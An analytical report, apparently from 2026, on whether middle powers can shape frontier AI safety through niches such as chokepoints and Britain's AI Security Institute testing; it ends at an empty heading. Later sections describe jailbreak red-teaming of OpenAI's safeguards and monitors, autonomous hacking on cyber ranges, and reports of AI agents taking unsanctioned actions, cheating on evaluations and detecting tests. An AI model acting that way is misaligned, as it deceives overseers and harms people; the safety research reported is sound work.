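# Can middle powers shape frontier AI safety through narrow niches?

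## Middle powers, frontier AI developers and what counts as influence

Middle powers are states with enough wealth, expertise and diplomatic reach to matter abroad but too little power to impose their preferences on others. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term usually covers substantial countries other than the United States and China, where companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. People use those models worldwide, so the risks, from help with biological weapons to automated hacking, also cross borders. Governments such as those of Britain, Canada, France and South Korea therefore have a stake in how a few foreign companies test, secure and release their models, but very little authority in the countries where those companies do this work.

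Several of these governments have adopted a niche strategy, concentrating on one narrow field to matter more there than their size would suggest. Britain, for example, tests models, and a Dutch company makes machines that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere. A country can become famous for such a specialty without changing any developer's safety practices (testing, safeguards, security, disclosure, and decisions to delay or withhold a model).

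### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers use a fixed threshold as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute, sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had crossed it as of July 2026.

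What separates them from the leaders is largely compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and the money to buy it. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves some 18% for everyone else together. Even this may flatter everyone else, since a data centre in Europe or Asia can belong to an American company. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (The count converts different chips into a common unit by their peak speed, so it is a rough guide to useful work.)

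Few governments could spend on this scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Britain's national AI plan drew commitments of a little over £14 billion in new inward investment, which is under 3% of that sum at any recent exchange rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so a government that matched it now would have to spend far more a year later to keep up.

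Past strength in public computing has not helped middle powers much. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares of AI supercomputers by May 2025 because large technology companies had come to dominate construction.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable, but it also argues that neither leader can be fully self-sufficient. A middle power that cannot build frontier AI itself may therefore still hold a niche that frontier developers need. For example, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip inside them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

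### A disputed label

In the sixteenth century, the Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero described a class of states between the great and the small that he thought were strong enough to stand without help. Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, revived the term "middle power" at the founding of the United Nations. Patrick (2026) recounts this history in *The Middle Power Moment* and finds that there is still no agreed definition, threshold or list of middle powers.

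Size is the obvious test of a middle power, but it doesn't match the countries people have in mind. *Foreign and defence policy*, an account of Australian practice, describes middle powers as usually ranking from roughly 6th to 30th among the world's economies and as inclined to activism on chosen issues. Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, notes in *Australia's Middle Power Diplomacy* (2024) that nearly everyone's list would include Norway and Singapore, with fewer than six million people each, and Indonesia, with some fifty times as many. The lists also change over time, and Evans recalls in *No Power?* (2012) that those of the 1980s tended to include China, because only the United States and the Soviet Union ranked above it.

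Evans prefers to define middle powers by their conduct, as states that build coalitions and act as good international citizens. Higgott (2026) replies that this picture was always overstated and is now out of date, since today's middle powers hedge between larger states issue by issue. Robertson and Carr (2023) go further in *Is anyone a middle power?*, asking what should happen to a concept that applies less and less to the real world.

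National pride leads some countries to resist the label "middle power". Alexander Downer, who followed Evans as foreign minister, insisted that Australia was a "pivotal" power, and Patrick expects India, Brazil, France and Britain to resist the label too. Others have embraced it. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to unite. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that his speech turned a descriptive term into a political doctrine.

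Defining middle powers by their conduct makes it harder to ask whether they can shape AI safety. GCSP's *The Agency of Middle Powers in a Fragmented and Polarised World* (2026) describes them as states that use their resources to advantage through selective leadership and work on specific issues. If that is the definition, asking whether middle powers can gain influence through a niche is nearly circular, because the term covers only states that already succeed in much this way. The question stays open if a middle power is instead defined as a state with real wealth and administrative capacity that is neither the United States nor China and cannot build frontier AI alone.

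Schwab and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. Their "AI middle-power" is a jurisdiction with no frontier developer at home whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity still gives it some purchase on how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. They chose this wording to avoid a test of economic advancement, which would have shut out Kenya and Nigeria, where officials are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. That is a good reason if the subject is law. It does mean that their category presupposes a little of the influence that a study of leverage has to establish, and it suits regulators better than suppliers: the Netherlands is not among their twenty, except through the rules of the European Union, which they count as a jurisdiction of its own. (Britain is an odd case under either definition. Google DeepMind has its headquarters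 in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American.)

### From niche diplomacy to national bets

The niche idea comes from diplomacy. Evans (1991), in the book launch speech *Australia's Foreign Relations in the World of the 1990s*, complained that earlier Australian policy had been little more than turning from one great protector to another. In *Australia's Middle Power Diplomacy* (1993), Evans called part of the alternative "niche" diplomacy. A country that practises it puts its money and staff into the few subjects where it can expect a worthwhile result, and leaves the rest to others. Evans said this requires an opening, because nobody wins prestige by pushing an idea before its time, and enough staff and diplomatic posts to see the matter through. Evans also acknowledged that the choice was partly forced, because a middle power can pursue only so many large issues at once.

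*Niche Diplomacy*, a collection of studies edited by the political scientist Andrew Cooper (1997), examined the practice at book length. Its premise was that the rigid hierarchy of the Cold War was loosening and that this let middle powers create niches for themselves. That premise may not hold today. Patrick judges that international politics remains bipolar for now, and by Epoch AI's estimates, two countries hold about four-fifths of AI compute.

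Another difference is that Evans's middle powers must persuade because they cannot impose their will. Some AI niches also depend on persuasion, but others rest on a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain that others must pass through and cannot soon replace. A state that controls a chokepoint can deny others access as well as try to persuade them.

| Country | Main bet | How it might reach a frontier developer |
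|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing models | Developers hand over models before release and repair what the testers find |
| Canada | Research talent | Researchers carry safety methods into the companies that hire them |
| France | A national developer, Mistral AI, and a voice in EU rules | Companies that want European customers must meet European duties |
| South Korea | Memory chips and an AI law | AI hardware needs the chips; companies serving Koreans come under the law |
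| Netherlands | Lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips | Makers of the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines |
| Singapore and Switzerland | Neutral convening | American and Chinese officials and companies can meet there without conceding anything |

These bets are very different. British testers deal with the developer directly, while a Dutch export licence affects a chip factory, several steps away from any decision about safeguards. The convening bet depends on trust from both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes "technological swing states", middle powers with both technical capacity and room for manoeuvre, which can broker agreement between rival systems of rules. Tran counts the opacity of AI as a resource for such brokers. The argument is about what these states could do, and they would still need two parties who want a deal.

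A country can also succeed in its niche without making frontier AI any safer, because much of the advice given to middle powers has other goals. Chatham House lists four routes to more control over AI at home, starting with specialisation in one part of the supply chain; the others are aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging among suppliers. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, think a chokepoint would be valuable in almost every future they consider, chiefly because it could keep a country from losing access to the best models. That worry is reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats frontier AI as a chokepoint itself, consisting of a few products and the cloud services behind them, and in June 2026 Washington briefly showed that it could close it to foreigners. But a government that uses its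 bargaining power to secure access has less left to influence how the developer tests or guards the model, and may even prefer not to annoy the supplier.

### Leverage, symbols and a scale of influence

Leverage is the ability to get another party to do something it would not otherwise have done. Symbolic influence is visibility, praise or signatures that change no one's conduct. Leverage does not require a threat. If a foreign laboratory finds a flaw that a company's own staff missed, and the company fixes it, the laboratory has changed the company's conduct, and the company may well be grateful. This kind of leverage lasts as long as the company keeps giving the laboratory access.

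A four-level scale helps to distinguish between results. The examples here are invented and involve an American developer and a country with a small government laboratory that is very good at finding out whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens.

1. A statement. At a summit in the country's capital the company signs a pledge to take biological risks seriously. Its engineers do on Monday what they did on Friday.
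2. Access or disclosure. The company lets the laboratory examine an unreleased model for two weeks and shares the results of its own tests.
3. A specific change to a model or practice. The laboratory discovers that users can get past the model's refusals by splitting one question across several languages. The company rebuilds the safeguard before release.
4. A change made against the resistance of the developer or its government. The laboratory finds another flaw, one that needs three months of work. The company wants to release on schedule, and Washington backs it. The country then threatens to withhold a component that the company's data centres need, and the company waits.

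The levels rank how hard it is to move the other party, not how much harm is prevented. A level 2 disclosure that reveals a serious danger could matter far more than a cosmetic repair at level 3, and a government might force through a level 4 change that proves useless. Reaching one level also doesn't naturally lead to the next. Schwab and colleagues found that governments gave almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on what they discover, so for most of them the developer decides whether to move from level 2 to level 3.

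### Would the developer have done it anyway?

Evans's favourite case of middle-power success shows why it is hard to say what counts as influence. In Evans's telling, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty of the early 1990s that banned those weapons, owed a great deal to Australian diplomacy. But the United States already wanted the treaty. James Baker, then secretary of state, told Evans in almost these words that Washington needed someone to take the lead who "wouldn't frighten the horses". Evans is hardly a disinterested witness, but if this account is right, Australia helped bring about a treaty that might otherwise have stalled. That is a real achievement, though it didn't require changing the American position. Similarly, an AI developer that wants its flaws found might invite a foreign laboratory to look for them. Fixing those flaws may be valuable, but we would learn little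 from it about what would happen if the developer preferred not to know.

For a repair at level 3, the comparison has to include other people who might have found the same flaw, such as the company's own staff, a rival institute or an independent researcher. Often, one of them would have found it later. Finding it sooner can still be worth a lot if they would have found it only after release, so it is often useful to ask how much time the laboratory saved.

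Publication dates are limited evidence of influence. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Its work may have prompted the companies' disclosures, or the companies may have had their own reasons to publish; the timing is consistent with both. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the institute's findings arrived, or a difference in conduct between developers that worked with the institute and similar ones that did not.

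Estimates of a middle power's influence can be too high or too low. A minister gains from claiming credit for a safer model, the company gains goodwill by granting it, and neither loses anything. But a company that expects a demanding test may also fix a problem before the testers arrive, in which case the test report contains no sign of it. Counting only visible fixes would miss this effect, while assuming it always occurs would let any institute claim success.

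Attribution is easiest at level 4, because a company's resistance is evidence that it acted under outside pressure. A company that argued against a delay and then accepted one would not have chosen it on its own, though someone still has to show which of several pressures made the company accept it.

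## When control of a narrow niche becomes bargaining power

Level 4 of the influence scale means getting a developer or its government to do something it would rather not do. One popular plan is for a middle power to own something the other side needs. Whether this gives the middle power bargaining power depends on what each side would lose in a dispute and whether the other side believes the middle power would start one.

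### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for the use of a shared network to coerce others. They observe that global networks tend to concentrate. A newcomer usually gains most by connecting to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The founding banks wanted something faster and more secure than telex and didn't intend it to be used for coercion.

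A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub. The United States could collect information flowing through American internet companies, but it lacked the legal machinery to make them cut other states off. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, yet the European Union, with its fragmented financial regulation, could control it only when the member states agreed unanimously. A middle power with a hub on its soil therefore also needs the legal authority to give the hub orders, and officials who can use that authority.

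The theory fits some AI niches better than others. An institute that tests models from several developers has a weak form of the panopticon effect, because it can notice weaknesses that recur across companies. But developers can decline to send it their models, whereas a bank can hardly avoid SWIFT. An irreplaceable machine is closer to a chokepoint. Even there, Farrell and Newman expected the benefits to go mainly to the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China, while other states could at most cause disruption.

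### Why owning a chokepoint may not be enough

An older idea from the British scholar Susan Strange helps to explain this pessimism. According to Ereli (2026) in *The Compute Hierarchy*, Strange thought that analysts dwelt on relational power, which lets one state get its way with another, and neglected structural power, which sets the terms on which everyone deals. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes her definition of structural power, which includes "the power to decide how things shall be done". This power comes from control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Ereli argues that compute has become a further source, on which the others increasingly depend.

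A country that controls a chokepoint may itself need American parts and software to make its product, borrow in dollars, and rely on American troops for its defence. Its monopoly is real, but the United States largely controls the system in which it operates.

Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a May 2026 essay by a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on Strange to set three conditions that a middle power must meet to have leverage:

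1. It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace. There should be few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way to innovate around it.
2. Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the owner.
3. The owner can withstand escalation for long enough to matter, whether the leading power retaliates in the same field or in another, such as finance or security.

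### A simple model of a threat

A little algebra makes it easier to see how these conditions interact. Suppose that a middle power (the owner) threatens to withhold its asset unless a target meets some demand. Let D be the target's loss if the owner goes ahead, q the chance that the target gives to this happening, and C the target's cost of complying. Refusal costs the target q × D on average, so it yields if

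q × D > C

This takes for granted that the owner will drop the threat once the target complies.

The target will base q on what it thinks the owner would really do. Going ahead costs the owner M, its own loss (mostly forgone sales), and R, the damage from any retaliation. Let V be what the owner gains by carrying out the threat. The threat is believable only if

M + R < V

V is easy to overestimate. The owner has to act only after the target has refused, so V has to come from things like the chance that the target gives in later, a reputation for following through, or approval at home, not simply from the value of the concession.

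Here are two threats that make the same demand. All the numbers are invented.

| | Total cut-off | Short delay |
|---|---|---|
| D: target's loss if the owner acts | 100 | 8 |
| C: target's cost of complying | 5 | 5 |
| M: owner's own loss | 40 | 2 |
| R: retaliation | 60 | 3 |
| V: owner's gain from acting | 10 | 10 |
| M + R, which must be below V | 100 | 5 |
| C ÷ D, which q must exceed | 5% | 62.5% |

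The total cut-off would hurt the target twenty times as much as complying would. But the owner would have to lose 100 to gain 10, and the target can see this. If the target puts q, the chance that the owner follows through, at 1%, it expects to lose 1 by refusing and 5 by complying, so it refuses. The short delay would do far less harm, but the owner would gain more than it lost by carrying it out. If the target puts q at 90%, it expects to lose 7.2 by refusing, so it is better off complying.

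A government that seemed angry or reckless enough might make the threat of a total cut-off work, since the cut-off needs only a slightly better than one-in-twenty chance of happening. But the country would have to cultivate a reputation for ruining itself, which would be an unusual policy and would probably hurt its exports even before any cut-off.

The short delay has limits too. It can't win any demand that costs the target 8 or more, which rules out anything like cancelling a valuable model. It also depends on mild retaliation. If R rises from 3 to 8, the owner no longer gains by acting, and the target has a say in what R is. (Retaliation usually costs the target something as well, so the owner can ask whether *that* threat is believable.)

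The model also gives reason to doubt Dylan's requirement that the leading power lose more than the owner. No inequality in the model includes both D and M. In the total cut-off, the target loses 100 and the owner 40, yet the threat fails. If nobody retaliated, a delay that made the owner lose 9 and the target 8 could still succeed. The comparison probably matters more in a long standoff, where the side losing faster may give in first. For a single short threat, it seems to be only a rule of thumb.

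There is some evidence that q can be very low even for an excellent chokepoint. Dylan interviewed former American officials about chip-export talks with the Netherlands, and none of them cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for Washington to hold back.

Research on sanctions points to other conditions that help coercion succeed. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, lists clear demands, support from other countries, the absence of a rescuer willing to supply the target, and low expectations of future conflict between the two sides. Middle powers allied to the United States expect little conflict with it, but Drezner notes that this also makes governments reluctant to threaten at all. He adds that governments controlling a hub are more likely to attempt coercion but aren't guaranteed to succeed. American financial sanctions had not won concessions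 from Iran or Venezuela, though the threat of secondary penalties did move allies in Europe. This is discouraging for a middle power, since it suggests that American pressure works especially well on allies.

A middle power can also use a threat to keep a leading power from doing something. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises governments to keep their leverage within allied coalitions and treat it as a deterrent rather than use it routinely. In the model, deterrence is attractive because C is often low. A leading power that already sells its AI models to an ally gives up little by continuing to do so. A new safety measure would require more of it, so the same chokepoint could be strong enough to protect access but too weak to win the measure.

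### Getting from a government to a company

The model has a single target, but pressure on a government does not automatically reach the company that decides how to test or release an AI model. A delay in delivering chipmaking machines first affects chip factories, then chip designers and cloud providers, and only later a frontier developer.

The owner could ask the developer's government to pass the pressure on to the developer. The US government can give a developer orders at short notice, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to certain models. But a government that gives in to a foreign demand still needs the legal authority to impose it on the developer, and the developer may fight it. The government might instead try to settle the dispute by offering something it controls more directly, such as a lower tariff.

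Alternatively, the owner could target the developer itself. D must then be the developer's own loss, and complying must reduce its risk of that loss. Chip shortages work poorly for this because they hit the whole industry. Suppose a developer expects a 90% chance of a shortage if it refuses a safety demand and an 80% chance if it agrees, because its rivals may refuse anyway. Agreeing lowers its expected loss by only a tenth of D. With the invented figures for the short delay, that is 0.8, much less than the 5 it would lose by complying, so the developer refuses even though the threat to the industry is credible.

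A lever that can target a single company avoids this problem. For example, its owner might deny a developer a public contract until the developer changes its practices. But the contract may be too small a part of a large company's revenue to influence it, and the levers that do the most damage are often hard to target at one company.

### Spending leverage on safety

Even a threat that reaches the right company can serve a purpose other than safety. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals with about $10 million to distribute, has separate headings for "Building leverage" and "Using leverage to make AI safer". The separation is sensible because a government may well build leverage and never use it to make AI safer.

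Suppose a middle power that controls a niche can make one believable threat this year. It could demand guaranteed access to the next generation of models, or a month of outside testing before their release. Access would help its own companies, and ministers could point to the results. Most of the gain from testing would go to foreigners, because safer models benefit people in every country that uses them, and if testing prevented an accident, few voters would ever know. A government that sincerely cares about safety could still choose access.

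The research group Forethought suggests that middle powers use America's need for their help against China to secure continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. A middle power following this plan is helping the United States move faster, so it would find it awkward to threaten a slowdown over a missing safeguard.

Safety demands do have one advantage, in that some are easy to meet. Giving foreign testers a model for two weeks might be only a small burden on a developer, so a threat too weak to win a trade concession could be enough. But Drezner's point about clear demands applies especially here, because a company can claim to be taking safety seriously whatever it does. Both sides can check a demand that the company let the country's laboratory examine the model before release and fix whatever it finds above a specified level of danger. Writing such a demand and checking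 compliance both take technical expertise, so a country with a chokepoint but no testers might win a promise it can't verify.

### When a chokepoint pays

The value of a chokepoint also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four scenarios: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The scenarios differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other cheap substitutes. These variables are related, since heavy reliance on compute could both speed up progress and help the leading country widen its lead.

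In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the leading developers are far ahead of their rivals. More compute brings dramatic gains, and the leaders stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States has the motive and the means to ration the best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that a place in the supply chain may then be some middle powers' best protection against being cut off. They judge chokepoints most valuable in the futures that most threaten these countries' economic and political standing.

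In the bargaining model, fast progress raises D, because losing a month of chip supply matters more. It also raises C, because a developer that waits a month for extra tests falls further behind. Control of a chokepoint might then secure access, or concessions that take no time, such as sharing test results, but it would be a less reliable way to make a company wait.

In the Tiered Access scenario, progress is slow and the gap is large. Middle powers would still want to be in a favoured tier, so a chokepoint would remain useful. Slow progress would leave more time to negotiate over testing, and a modest delay would set a developer back less. It would also give the target more time to develop a substitute before the asset became critical.

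Transform or Die fits the part of the grid where progress is fast but cheap models stay close to the best ones. In that case, being cut off from a few American products matters less, and countries would have to adapt quickly to a technology that almost anyone could obtain. Leverage over a handful of frontier developers would address less of the danger, since many others could release models nearly as capable. Control of a hardware chokepoint might still provide some leverage, because all of these models need chips to run.

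Adopt for Advantage would fit most naturally where progress is slow and the gap is small. A chokepoint would still earn money in that scenario, but it would probably bring less political leverage than in the other three. A government might get more from helping its hospitals and firms use AI well.

These worlds can also turn into one another, and a chokepoint may take decades to build. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, which Winter-Levy and colleagues cite as an example of a successful bet.

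### How niches decay

Using bargaining power tends to weaken it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). China appeared to succeed when it withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, but Drezner judges that this weakened China's ability to coerce in the long term. Similarly, Farrell and Newman describe how Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after Washington cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers.

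An owner can keep its leverage for longer by asking for little, provided that the target doesn't fear a much larger demand later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target could build a substitute for 30. If the owner makes a demand costing 5 every year, the target expects to pay 50 over ten years, so the substitute is worth building. If each demand costs only 2, the target expects to pay 20 and may put up with it.

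Drezner expects leverage to be more fragile in sectors open to disruptive innovation and more secure where the technology requires massive fixed investment. By this reasoning, leverage from chip machinery should last longer than leverage from model testing, where a rival institute could perhaps catch up by hiring a few good researchers or adopting a better method. However, RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that leading powers will still depend on outside resources and other players, even though the gap between them and the middle powers may grow.

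Secrecy would help, but it is probably too late for that. Drezner observes that networks often became powerful levers while nobody thought of them that way, which put the eventual targets at ease. Middle powers are now discussing chokepoints in public, which warns potential targets. According to Dylan, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has even suggested an "ASML strategy", named after the Dutch company that makes lithography machines.

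## Britain's AI Security Institute and what its tests change

As prime minister, Sunak backed a very different niche. In 2023 his government set up a laboratory, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to find out what the most capable AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. AISI has no equivalent of a lithography machine to withhold, so its access depends on developers finding its work useful or gaining from being seen to cooperate.

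### From taskforce to institute

The institute started as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that is slightly more than Anthropic spent per day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A testing laboratory costs little compared with what AI companies spend, which is part of its appeal to a middle power.

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to AISI, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at about the same time. By February 2024 it had added 23 researchers and begun testing unreleased models, according to its own record of its work. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco,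 close to the companies. In late 2024 it published pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done with its American counterpart. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". They wanted the institute to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. Its work has stayed broader than the new name suggests, and since then its researchers have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, and whether a model would sabotage research into AI safety.

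AISI also pays for research elsewhere. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which supports work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, announced its first 60 grants. New partners had brought the fund to £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 a project. An earlier scheme, for making society more resilient to AI, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. Since 2024 AISI has also given away Inspect, a software toolkit for testing models. AISI can do all of this without AI developers' permission, but the effect on safety practices is hard to trace, because a company that adopts a published method doesn't have to say where it came from.

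### Voluntary terms

AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* all describe the testing as voluntary. AISI therefore can't demand access to a model or delay its release, even if testers want more time or have found something alarming. It can report its concerns to the developer and to ministers.

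In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first offering it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. ITPro asked the company why but had received no answer by publication. AISI has since regained access. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the earlier arrangement "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspect, of the American government.

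AISI has been adding company partners. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. These agreements make it less dependent on any one company, but each company can still refuse to cooperate.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, so anyone, including AISI, can test these models without an invitation. But a developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. AISI and its American counterpart tested the hacking abilities of one of these open-weight models, Kimi K3, in July 2026. That month AISI also estimated that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So if AISI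 helps a company fix a hole in a closed model's safeguards, people may be able to get similar abilities without those safeguards about half a year later. At least for hacking, this means that any repair at level 3 of the influence scale is useful for only a fairly short time.

### One test from access to publication

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of a test by AISI that began in May 2025. It covered the safeguards against biological misuse in two products OpenAI was about to release, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on a wide range of harmful requests.

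OpenAI started by giving the testers far more access than a customer gets. They had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the monitors, which are separate AI models that check for dangerous conversations. OpenAI could switch off individual protections so that the testers could attack one component at a time, and it stopped its system from banning their accounts.

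AISI then attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. Their technical teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI sent its findings to OpenAI in more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI decided what to do about each. Depending on the report, it changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or gave extra training to its classifiers, the models that sort harmful material from harmless. For example, OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring. It also fixed a group of configuration errors that had let harmful material pass without triggering any check.

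By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they set off many warnings while developing them. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

The public learned about this in September, after both products were on sale. OpenAI described the kinds of fix it had made, but it didn't list the reports or say how many it had left unfixed, which would be more useful for judging the safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list would help attackers. AISI said in its own account, published alongside OpenAI's, that the work was meant to help developers with their security and give governments a better understanding of the risks. The British government therefore learns from a test even if the company changes nothing.

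### Two simulated networks

That test measured how hard it is to make a model misbehave. AISI also measures what a model could do if somebody succeeded. It tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the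 ordinary office systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to clear both ranges. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's existing ranges were becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

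AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defending computer systems, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so.

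| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Hardened, with an expert design review |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | Little | Endpoint protection and other standard controls |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Models that finished | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |
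| A model that did not | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Some headlines compared the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI needed to build the range. As *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out, that compares passing a test with making it. More strikingly, the models had to do original research to get in. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

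Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would be less than 5% likely. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack. Nobody was watching the network, so the model could set off alarms without consequence. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection that did not work well inside the simulation.

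There was also a mistake. An error in the network's setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI plans to separate the two problems next time, with one starting point outside the network and another inside. The error makes it hard to say how good the Astra models are at breaking in from outside, but it matters less for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed on the same range. (AISI thinks that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.)

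AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human guide could take the models further. Its other work suggests that test scores could be too high or too low. In July 2026 it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may have inflated their scores. In April an open-source agent confined to a test environment identified the organisation testing it. A model that can detect a test might behave differently during it.

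### What developers changed afterwards

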